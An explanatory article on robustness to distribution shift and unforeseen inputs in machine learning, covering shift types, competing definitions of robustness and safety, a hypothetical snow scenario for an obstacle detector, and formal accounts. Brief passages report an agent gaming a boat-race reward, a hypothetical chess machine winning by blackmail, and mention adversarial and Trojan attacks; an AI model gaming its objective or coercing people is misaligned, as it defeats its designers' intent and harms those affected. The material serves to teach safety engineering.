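# Robustness to Unforeseen Inputs and Distribution Shift in AI System Design

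## Why trained models meet inputs their designers did not foresee

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. To build one that finds obstacles in photographs, engineers collect many photographs, mark the obstacles in them, and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The examples come from the past. In use, the program receives photographs from other places and seasons, and occasionally of things that were not in the examples. It may do badly on these even if its test results were excellent. Robustness is the degree to which a stated property of a system, usually its performance, stays stable under a stated range of such changes, though definitions vary.

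Most of the theory is written in terms of probability distributions. The training distribution is the one from which the designers drew their examples. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs and their correct answers when the model is in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. An unforeseen input is one of a kind that neither the training data nor the designers' analysis included.

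### Learning from an average

Most models come out of one procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let x stand for an input such as a picture, y for the correct answer, or label, and f for a candidate model. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad the answer f(x) is when the truth is y; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Over n training examples the average loss, or empirical risk, is

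R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and ERM consists in choosing the f for which this average is lowest. The designers really care about the risk, which is the expected loss over a whole distribution p of inputs and labels:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows p.

Nobody can collect the entire population of data, so *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, describes the average loss over the training examples as a practical estimate of the risk, or expected loss over that population (section *Environment and Distribution Shift*). The estimate becomes less reliable as the distribution in later use departs from the one behind the examples. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observed in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume the two distributions match. Dietterich pointed out in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that learning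 theory gives guarantees only when they are equal. Hodge, Paterson and Habli, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), call the premise that the distributions match the "closed-world assumption" and report that developers often make it.

Suppose a car uses a forward camera and a model to recognise obstacles. On test images it was not trained on, the model errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. If 95% of the images in use come from the day and 5% from the night, its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If the owner then starts working late shifts and the mix becomes 60% day and 40% night, the same model's average error more than triples to 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%.

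ERM does little to prevent this. In a training set with the same 95/5 mix, removing one percentage point of day error lowers the average loss exactly as much as removing nineteen points of night error, so the night pictures have little influence on which model is chosen. Snow is a worse problem because the data contain none, so model A has no error figure for it. If a tenth of the pictures in use showed snow, with 85% day and 5% night, the average error would be between 2.7% (never wrong in snow) and 12.7% (always wrong), and the training data cannot narrow that range.

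Real detectors behave in much the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used clear daytime street scenes to set an existing object detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports an object, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The paper also explains that the usual statistical guarantees do not hold because weather persists for minutes, so the pictures a car takes in fog are not random draws from a mixed pool.

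Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes excluded from training. A combined score for finding and locating objects fell by up to 62.9% in relative terms, with the largest fall at night. This percentage cannot be read as an error rate. Mahin and colleagues attribute the fall to the environment alone, but the clear and adverse scenes come from two separate collections, so differences in camera and place may account for part of it.

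### How the two distributions can differ

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input. In the standard kinds of distribution shift, one factor changes while another stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learned to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The late shifts of model A's owner also cause covariate shift, because more of the pictures are dark but the correct answer for any given picture stays the same. Hodge and colleagues add more mundane causes, such as a camera that produces blurred images, or a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses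 Fahrenheit.

Amos Storkey argued, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that covariate shift need not do any harm by itself. Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their smoking habits, and a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. The risk for someone with given habits does not depend on what other people do (Storkey sets passive smoking aside), so a model with the right p(y | x) for every x needs no correction. Model A does not meet that condition. It is much worse in the dark, so its rare mistakes become common when p(x) shifts toward dark inputs.

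Under **label shift**, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, a disease may cause the same symptoms every year while its prevalence rises and falls. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) then changes too. Suppose 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people have a symptom. When 1% of people are ill, someone with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. When 10% are ill, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. A model trained when prevalence was 1% will badly underestimate this probability in an epidemic.

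Under **concept shift**, p(y | x) changes because the labels change meaning, while p(x) may stay the same. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. The camera would face concept shift if the manufacturer decided that an empty plastic bag on the road no longer counted as an obstacle.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and label shift depends partly on causation. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift where x causes y, and label shift where y causes x, as when a model predicts diseases from the symptoms they cause. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) records that covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift". It also notes a criticism that these two assumptions alone are too narrow for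 common tasks. In practice, p(x) and p(y | x) may both change at once.

Designers often introduce the shift themselves when they collect the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but would have been useless for real patients. Another company trained a roadside detector partly on scenes from a game engine, in which every roadside had the same texture. The detector learned to recognize that texture and failed in a real car. Deploying a model can also cause a shift. If a lender finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often and starts to lend on that basis, applicants will soon buy Oxfords without any improvement in their finances.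 Attackers can also alter inputs on purpose, a special case with its own literature.

### Inputs with no training examples

The cartoon cat belongs to a class in the training data, but Dietterich's research group at Oregon State University faced the harder case of inputs that belong to none. To help monitor the health of streams, the group trained a vision system to assign insects to 54 taxonomic groups, and it did well on a separate test set. The researchers then considered that a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs, and other species of bugs and worms. Their training method had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one per group, so the system had to label every picture of a twig as an insect. It gave such pictures low confidence only some of the time, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem.

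Authors disagree about how to classify the arrival of a new class. Hodge and colleagues use it to illustrate label shift, whereas *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives it as an example of covariate shift. It fits neither formula well. Label shift, for example, requires p(x | y) to stay fixed, but a class with no training examples has no earlier p(x | y) to compare with. It is cleaner to treat inputs of a new kind separately.

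A situation can be new to a system, just as a class can. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The car's radar had first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, so the designers' analysis had overlooked a common event.

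Even when designers foresee a condition, the system may not handle it. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone, and when the company began to drop radar in 2021, it developed software to detect degraded camera vision. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions, such as glare, that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. So far, the agency has raised concerns and upgraded its inquiry, but it has not found a defect.

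### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich sorts these difficulties by what a system's model of the world contains. *Known unknowns* are uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly. The designers define a variable, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and give it a probability distribution, which the program updates as observations come in. *Unknown unknowns* are aspects that the model does not capture. For a system with a day/night variable, whether the next picture will be dark is a known unknown, because night pictures have a probability of 5% and a known error rate of 20%. Snow has neither, so it would be an unknown unknown for the system even if the engineers knew about it. It would be an unforeseen input in the strict sense only if it were also missing from the engineers' analysis.

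Why not put everything into the model? Dietterich's first answer is that nobody can. AI researchers long ago described two obstacles. The qualification problem is that no one can list all the preconditions of an action: a car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, and also the absence of a potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is the mirror image, that no one can list all the consequences. Dietterich's second answer is that a complete model would be a bad idea even if it were possible, because of a rough rule from learning theory:

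error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size.

By this rule, a model twice as complex needs twice the data for the same error rate, and a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. He then surveys eight research ideas for doing so.

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use terms, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness that would remain however often an experiment was repeated, and epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge that more information could reduce. Some night pictures may be so dark that no model could find the obstacle in them, and that part of model A's 20% is aleatoric. The absence of any figure for snow is epistemic, and a winter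 of photography would greatly reduce that uncertainty. Risk, as an expected loss under a known distribution, can include the darkness but not the snow. According to the review, machine learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. This is narrower than ignorance of the world, since there can be little uncertainty about a model's parameters even when they do not account for snow.

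### Why every method needs an assumption

One might hope for a method that copes with whatever shift comes along. A short argument in *Environment and Distribution Shift* rules it out. Suppose a method receives labelled training pictures of cats and dogs, plus any number of unlabelled pictures from deployment. In one possible world nothing has shifted. In another, everything people used to call a cat is now a "dog" and the reverse, while the pictures stay the same:

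p_train(x) = p_deploy(x), but p_train(y | x) = 1 − p_deploy(y | x).

The method receives identical data in both worlds, so it cannot determine which world it is in and must return the same classifier. If that classifier is right on 95% of pictures in the unshifted world, it is right on 5% in the swapped one. In general, an accuracy of a becomes 1 − a, so no method can exceed 50% accuracy in both worlds.

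The textbook calls this case pathological, and a few labelled pictures from deployment would expose the swap, but relying on them assumes that such labels will be available. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* states more generally that, for both numerical and categorical labels, neither the new labels nor even their overall distribution can be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the nature of the shift. Every method for robustness therefore assumes something about how the world may change, such as that p(y | x) stays the same, that p(x | y) stays the same, or that change is gradual. It is fair to ask which assumption a method makes and how anyone would notice if that assumption were false.

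Even a true assumption about the shift may not be enough to correct for it. Suppose snow causes pure covariate shift, so the right answer for each picture stays the same. The standard correction multiplies the loss on each training example by p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), to make the training set resemble deployment. But p_train(x) is zero for snow pictures, so the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to multiply. Model A's designers would also have to assume that obstacles look similar enough in snow and sunshine for a model trained on sunny pictures to work in snow, and they could test that only with pictures of snow.

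## How AI textbooks define robustness and safety

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) notes that three highly influential machine learning textbooks, by Hastie and colleagues (2009), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), have no index entry for "robustness". A book can cover the subject under another name, though. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls it out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good performance on data unlike the training data, and makes it one of the book's four topics. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) treats changing data as a maintenance problem, because performance degrades after deployment and a team has to keep measuring it and updating the model. Measuring performance is easiest when the right answer becomes available without extra work. Google Maps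 can compare its estimate with the actual travel time at the end of a trip, but a car manufacturer usually doesn't find out when a car passes a snow-covered object that its camera missed.

Freiesleben and Grote attribute part of the confusion to differing purposes. Makers of self-driving cars have to worry about deliberate attacks on their models. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus can ignore attacks, but has to worry that the forecast will change how people behave. Freiesleben and Grote's own definition of robustness doesn't specify what should stay stable or under which changes, and the textbooks that do define robustness specify these very differently.

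### Stable under which changes?

The most exact definition comes from a book about building software products around models, Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). Its chapter *Safety* expresses robustness as a condition on pairs of inputs:

∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′).

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and the model f must give the same answer for any two inputs closer than ε. Designers choose d, so they must first decide which changes the model should be robust against, and they can only name changes that somebody has anticipated. For a model that reads traffic signs, they might count a tilted sign or blur from rain on the lens as a small change.

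No useful model meets the condition everywhere. A picture of an empty road can be turned into a picture of a lorry through a series of intermediate pictures, each within ε of the one before. If a model met the condition everywhere, its answer could not change at any step, so it would give the same answer for the lorry as for the empty road. Kästner therefore applies the test to single predictions, checking whether all the neighbours of a given picture receive the same label. The condition also does not require the label to be correct. If model A, the obstacle detector, labelled every snowy picture "clear road", those predictions would be perfectly robust.

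The index entry for "robustness" in Hendrycks (2025), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has sub-entries for gamed proxies, adversarial examples and Trojan attacks, but none for weather or other natural changes. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In a well-known example of gaming a proxy, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

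An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. In an example from Hendrycks, a simple classifier multiplies ten input numbers by weights of +1 or −1 and adds the results to get a score of −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of class A. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.5 shifts each in the direction that raises the score. Together, the ten shifts add 5, raising the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. If the attacker could alter only one number, they could move a probability of 88% no further than 82%. Ten shifts in random directions would all raise the score only once in 1,024 tries on average, so a model's performance under ordinary noise is a poor guide to its performance under attack. Performance under attack is also a poor guide to performance in conditions such as snow, which changes a picture far more than the small alterations that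 many defences address.

*Safety and Robustness*, a handbook entry from the European research network TAILOR, describes an older distinction in which safety deals with threats without malicious intent and security deals with intentional ones. It adds that AI research has blurred the two.

Standards bodies also define these terms. The table gives definitions from the software glossary of the engineers' association IEEE (610.12, 1990), the AI vocabulary (22989, 2022) and safety guide (Guide 51, 2014) of the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US standards agency NIST. The NIST framework takes its wording from an earlier ISO/IEC document.

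| Document | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 610.12 | Robustness | How far a system or component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Robustness | Ability to keep up a level of performance under any circumstances |
| NIST framework | Robustness | Ability to keep up a level of performance under a variety of circumstances |
| NIST framework | Safety | Under defined conditions, not endangering life, health, property or the environment |
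| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable |

No system can be robust under "any circumstances", because no model can be right both before and after the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Robustness under "a variety of circumstances" is achievable, but whoever claims it decides which circumstances count. Under NIST's framework, a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings, which makes part of safety a requirement of robustness. Kästner disagrees: "Robustness is fundamentally about reliability, not safety."

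### Harm, risk and missing knowledge

The most careful definition of safety comes from Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, who borrowed it from general engineering. Each outcome of a system has a cost, and an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. A needless tap on the brakes with nobody behind is unwanted but cheap, whereas hitting a pedestrian is a harm. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. With p(o) for the probability of outcome o, c(o) for its cost and τ for the threshold, this comes to

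risk = Σ p(o) c(o), summed over the outcomes with c(o) > τ.

When p is unknown or only partly known, the uncertainty is epistemic. Safety then means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Varshney's textbook *Trust in Machine Learning*, later published as *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, builds on these ideas. The safety chapter in Manning's edition applies them to a fictional lender. It associates ordinary randomness with probability and missing knowledge with possibility.

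Varshney gives several reasons why, on this definition, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) covers only part of safety. The standard corrections for distribution shift are unavailable when the deployment distribution cannot be known. Even when the training examples come from the right distribution, they may include none from its rare regions, where the model's outputs then depend entirely on the assumptions built into the learning method. A low average error also guarantees little to someone who uses a model only a few times. If a clinic uses a model with a true error rate of 2% on ten patients, it has an 18% chance of at least one mistake, and a single mistake makes the error rate among those patients 10%. Finally, the usual loss function measures the gap between prediction and truth but not the harm to people, so with a loss of 0 or 1, missing a cardboard box counts as much as missing a child.

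Some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty because they hold that a probability can express any state of knowledge. Varshney acknowledges this view but keeps the distinction. It can be useful in practice. Suppose one engineer guesses that model A misses half of all obstacles in snow, and another has measured that it does. Both would calculate the same expected loss, but only the first could expect a few weeks of collecting winter photos to change the estimate much.

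Varshney and Kästner disagree about how serious a harm must be to count as a safety concern. Varshney separates applications with serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, from those where mistakes are harmless and risk minimisation is enough. The second group includes choosing which news story a web portal shows at the top. Kästner calls it a mistake to neglect safety outside traditionally dangerous industries, and gives examples of harm that include a noisy, malfunctioning smart alarm and social media feeds that contribute to mental health problems. A system that ranks stories for millions of readers could therefore need safety engineering by Kästner's account but not by Varshney's.

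Hendrycks starts from a formula that sums over hazards h:

risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h).

Distribution shift is one of the hazards. The other factors depend on who is exposed to the hazard and how easily it harms them, so shorter exposure lowers the risk even if nobody can change the hazard. The formula is not meant to be exact, and it works badly for rare disasters. If 999 events each do damage of 4 and one does damage of 10,000, the large event raises the mean from 4 to about 14 but leaves the median at 4. Anyone whose records lack that event will greatly underestimate the average.

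Hendrycks calls such an event a black swan if most people could not have predicted it. The example is a turkey whose every experience shows that the farmer is kind, until it is taken to the slaughterhouse. Whether something is a black swan therefore depends on what people know, whereas Dietterich's unknown unknowns depend on what a system's model contains. Snow is an unknown unknown for model A, but it would hardly be a black swan to people familiar with winter. Hendrycks's tool for such inputs is anomaly detection, which he classifies under monitoring rather than robustness.

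### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Kästner defines reliability as the absence of defects, or how often a system or component does what its specification requires. Kästner distinguishes this from safety with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a tank stores flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and explode more violently. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises too far prevents the dangerous state, even if the walls are thin.

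A more reliable system can carry more risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a thin-walled tank bursts once in 1,000 years and does one unit of damage, while a thick-walled tank bursts once in 5,000 years and does ten units. The thick tank is five times as reliable, but its expected damage is 0.002 units per year, twice the thin tank's 0.001.

An accident can also happen when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, one of Hendrycks's examples, had thrusters to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to switch them off on landing. When the legs unfolded above the surface, the sensors registered the movement as a touchdown, the software cut the thrusters, and the craft crashed. Kästner lists two other reasons a system of reliable parts may be unsafe: the designers may have made a wrong assumption, or someone may operate the system outside its specified conditions. Model A could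 fail for either reason when it snows.

Much of the apparent conflict over "reliability" comes from different uses of the word, which an engineer can translate between without changing the vehicle. Hendrycks uses it for the probability that an adverse event will not happen and counts it in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. On that scale, model A has about 1.7 nines by day, with one error expected in every 50 pictures, and 0.7 by night, with one in every five. *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2020) lists basic accuracy and reliability as separate dimensions of trust, while Kästner treats accuracy as one way of improving reliability.

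A more important question is whether a model can be called safe before anyone knows where it will be used. Kästner says it can't, because software does harm only through its surroundings, such as when it controls a machine or a person acts on its output. By this argument, no score on a test set can show that a model is safe. Hendrycks devotes a chapter to making individual AI systems safer, with topics such as deception and the pursuit of power. A system that deceives or pursues power acts on its own, and its tendencies help determine what harm it can do. But Hendrycks also warns, in another chapter, against studying any component in isolation.

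### Objectives that leave something out

Russell and Norvig (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard general textbook, attribute the problem to the objectives people give machines. Most AI research follows what they call the standard model, in which people supply a complete objective and the machine pursues it. In chess, the rules supply the objective. For driving, nobody can write it down in full, and "a strict goal of safety requires staying in the garage", since every journey carries some risk. Even the chess objective is unsafe if the machine can act beyond the board, because it could win by blackmailing its opponent. They conclude that nobody can foresee every way in which a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. They want machines to pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, because such machines have reason to act cautiously, ask permission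 and defer to people.

They also state the result that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. For example, a machine might estimate that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the machine proposes the action and the owner stops it whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly and in time, which would be difficult for a passenger at motorway speed.

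This is uncertainty about what people want, which is a different problem from model A's trouble in snow. A car could understand its passengers' wishes perfectly and still fail to detect a person in a white coat. The solution is also mostly a proposal even in the book, where Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of the technical material stays within the standard model.

### Model A in its first snow

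Suppose model A receives images of snow for the first time while its vehicle is on a busy road. Its output flips between "obstacle" and "clear" from one image to the next. A check in the vehicle's software detects this and stops the vehicle in a lane of moving traffic. There was nothing ahead of the vehicle, and although it hasn't been hit from behind, it could be.

The model is not robust under the ISO/IEC definition, because its performance fell. Under NIST's short definition, the answer depends on which circumstances are listed, so a manufacturer that had listed only rain, fog and darkness could still call the model robust. The model is not robust under IEEE's definition, but the vehicle might be if its requirements include stopping whenever the camera becomes unreliable, because it would then have worked correctly under stressful conditions.

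Kästner's condition gives the oddest result. The predictions were not robust, because two nearly identical pictures received different labels, yet that difference triggered the stop. If the model had labeled every picture "clear", it would have passed the test and the vehicle would have kept driving blind. Because the episode involved no attacker and no gamed proxy, Hendrycks would treat it mostly as a matter of monitoring, and the monitoring worked. The verdicts could differ even with agreement on every fact of the case, because the definitions differ on whether to judge the model or the vehicle and on which changes count.

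Freiesleben and Grote mention a real system in a similar position. In training conditions it detected diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many photographs because the lighting was poor. It left the affected patients unscreened but did not misdiagnose them. Freiesleben and Grote class this as a robustness problem.

Whether the halt was safe is a harder question. NIST's definition covers only defined conditions, so it doesn't apply if nobody had defined snow as one. Under Guide 51, the halt was safe if the risk of a rear-end collision was tolerable, which somebody has to decide. Kästner's definition gives a clearer answer. A hazard is a condition in which an accident can happen, and the goal of safety engineering is to keep systems out of hazards. A car stopped in a live lane is in a hazard, so the design is at fault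 even if every driver behind manages to brake. In Hendrycks's formula, exposure also grows with every minute the car stands there. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the designers gave the vehicle the objective of not hitting anything ahead and left out the traffic behind.

Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty, and the halt reduced uncertainty but may have increased risk. In an invented example, any collision causes 100 units of harm and an obstacle lies ahead on 1% of snowy stretches. Nobody knows how often model A misses obstacles in snow, so the expected harm of driving on is anywhere between 0, if it never misses them, and 0.01 × 100 = 1, if it always does. If accident records show that another vehicle hits a car stopped in a live lane in 0.5% of cases, the expected harm of halting is 0.5. Halting therefore replaces an unknown expected harm with a known one in the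 middle of the possible range, and the definition does not specify how to weigh risk against uncertainty. If the car could pull over onto a hard shoulder, where the chance of a collision might be 0.01%, the expected harm would fall to 0.01 and the designers would hardly have to choose. To do that, the car would have to be able to find the shoulder when it cannot trust its camera.

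## Formal accounts of robustness and their limits

Freiesleben and Grote deal with the disagreements among textbooks and standards through a definition that has four blanks, which anyone who calls something robust must fill in. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, and the *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the set of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

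d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two states of the target. The expression do(M = m) comes from the theory of causation and means that something sets M to the value m. The condition holds if the target would stay within the tolerance after such a change, even if the change never happens.

Suppose the target for model A, the obstacle detector, is its average error, and the modifier is the deployment distribution. The domain is every mix of day and night pictures with at most 40% night, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. If n is the share of night pictures, the error is 2% + 18% × n. It is 2.9% at the original 5% night and 9.2% at 40% night. This rise of 6.3 points exceeds the tolerance, so model A is not robust. If the manufacturer limits the domain to 30% night, the error rises by at most 4.5 points and the same model is robust. Raising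 the tolerance to 7 points instead would also make it robust.

Freiesleben and Grote leave these choices to the user, because the right ones depend on the context. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The target can also be something other than performance. In Kästner's condition, the target is a single prediction, the modifier is the picture, the domain is every picture within ε, and the tolerance is zero.

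### Robustness and its neighbours

A model generalises, in the usual sense, if it does well on new examples from the training distribution. Learning theory's guarantees cover only this case, so robustness research proceeds mostly by experiment, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Freiesleben and Grote treat generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary because there is little point in asking whether a model's performance is stable if that performance is poor to begin with.

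Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, separate the two ideas completely. They postulate that robustness is independent of accuracy, so a model that gives every picture the same label counts as perfectly robust, as it does under Kästner's condition. The separation lets them prove a useful bound. Suppose a model has accuracy a, a shift changes the correct label of a share b of the pictures, and it changes the model's output on a share c. Then

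accuracy after the shift ≥ a − b − c.

The bound holds because a model that was right about a picture is still right if neither the correct label nor the output changes, so accuracy falls by at most b + c. Suppose model A is right on 97.1% of pictures, and thin fog completely hides the obstacle in 1% of them and changes the output on 4%. Its accuracy in fog is then at least 92.1%. Engineers could estimate c without labelling anything, by adding artificial fog to old pictures and counting how many outputs change. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a measure that needs no labels, for covariate shift, and reports that it distinguishes models better than accuracy does. However, the bound requires a recipe for turning old pictures into new ones, which nobody has for conditions they have not thought of.

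Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data, and it assumes that p(y | x) stays the same. Robustness does not require this assumption. If the manufacturer decides that plastic bags no longer count as obstacles, p(y | x) changes and extrapolation no longer applies, but the manufacturer can still ask how much model A's error changes. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. They add that the range of a set of pictures is hard to determine because its boundary can be defined in several ways.

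Their comparison of robustness with uncertainty matters more for safety. An estimate of uncertainty weights each scenario by its probability, whereas robustness counts every scenario in the domain equally. Suppose the car makes one trip in a hundred entirely at night and the others with the usual mix. The expected error is 0.99 × 2.9% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 3.1%, which looks harmless. But the error on the night trip is 20%, so model A fails any tolerance below 17 points if the domain includes such trips. The same concern with the worst case motivates training methods that minimise the worst expected loss over a set of distributions.

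### Can a stated domain contain an unforeseen input?

A definition of robustness relative to a domain cannot cover unforeseen inputs if the domain is a list of conditions, such as rain, fog and darkness. Grote and colleagues read the domain roughly as the changes that one can reasonably expect in the context, so a change that nobody expected lies outside it.

A domain can also be defined by a rule, which can cover inputs that nobody has imagined. "Any change to at most a hundred pixels" includes a scratch on the lens, a dead insect, and objects that no engineer ever considered. A rule can also define a set of distributions, such as all those in which at least 90% of the pictures still come from the old mix. The rest may show snow, a burning lorry or anything else. Even if model A gets all of them wrong, its error is at most 0.9 × 2.9% + 10%, or 12.6%, which is 9.7 points above its error on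 the old mix. With a tolerance of 10 points, model A is therefore robust to every unforeseen input, provided that such inputs make up no more than a tenth of its inputs.

This guarantee is real and required no pictures of snow, but it is weak because it assumes the worst about every new picture. In a snowstorm all the pictures are new, so the bound rises to 100%. Widening the rule to cover every possible change does not help, as the swapped labels of cats and dogs showed. Freiesleben and Grote accordingly say that universal domains make little sense.

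The definition also concerns how a system would behave, whether or not anyone knows it. Model A might already be robust to snow, if the shapes it learned in sunshine happen to work there too. Its designers could add "snow" to the domain and the claim might be true, but they would have no grounds for it.

### Four plausible principles that cannot all hold

Even when everyone agrees on the domain, it is possible to ask for too much. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this with tools from logic. A behaviour, in this setting, is anything an observer can say about a model's output, such as "it reports an obstacle". A model shows a behaviour robustly on an input if it also shows it on every relevantly similar input. Hornischer leaves "trustworthy" undefined and asks only that it obey four principles:

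- **Factivity.** If a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows that behaviour on the input itself.
- **Robustness.** Whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- **Countermodels.** If a model sometimes fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, there is at least one input on which it robustly fails to show it. For "it reports an obstacle", a clear picture of an empty road should do.
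- **Moore-closure.** If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the statement that the model either shows it already or cannot be tricked into it by a small change. The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I do not know it".

The robustness principle has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago will read the right time. Most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, because looking a minute earlier would have misled them. By analogy, a correct output does not deserve trust if a slight change to the picture would make it wrong.

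Suppose a trustworthy output must survive every change to a picture smaller than some fixed distance ε, however small. Suppose also that the realistic pictures form a connected space, meaning that a continuous path of realistic pictures leads from any one of them to any other. Then a trustworthy output appears on every realistic picture or on none.

1. Suppose the opposite: "obstacle" is a trustworthy output, and model A gives it for a picture s of a lorry but not for a picture s′ of an empty road.
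2. Take a continuous path from s to s′, such as a film of the lorry driving away. Cut it into N equal stages, which gives the pictures s₀ = s, s₁, s₂, …, s_N = s′. A continuous path with two endpoints is uniformly continuous, so for a large enough N every picture is closer than ε to the next.
3. Model A gives "obstacle" for s₀. The output must survive any change smaller than ε, so model A also gives it for s₁.
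4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂, and so on to s_N. Model A therefore reports an obstacle on the empty road, which contradicts the first step.

A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. If it needs 1,000 steps at one ε, it might need 10,000 at a tenth of that ε, and the last picture still gets the same label as the first.

A similar chain of pictures showed that Kästner's condition fails when applied to every input, but Hornischer's condition is weaker. It covers only realistic pictures and requires only one output to be stable. A manufacturer might want "obstacle" to be stable but accept that "clear" may flip at the slightest change. The proof still holds, because it never uses the stability of "clear". Adding a third output, "not sure", between the two would not help, because the chain would then cross the border between "obstacle" and "not sure".

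Connectedness is the assumption most open to attack, and Hornischer claims only that it has some intuitive plausibility. Digital pictures have discrete pixel values, so no continuous path runs between them. But the proof requires only a chain of small steps, which a film with a high enough frame rate provides.

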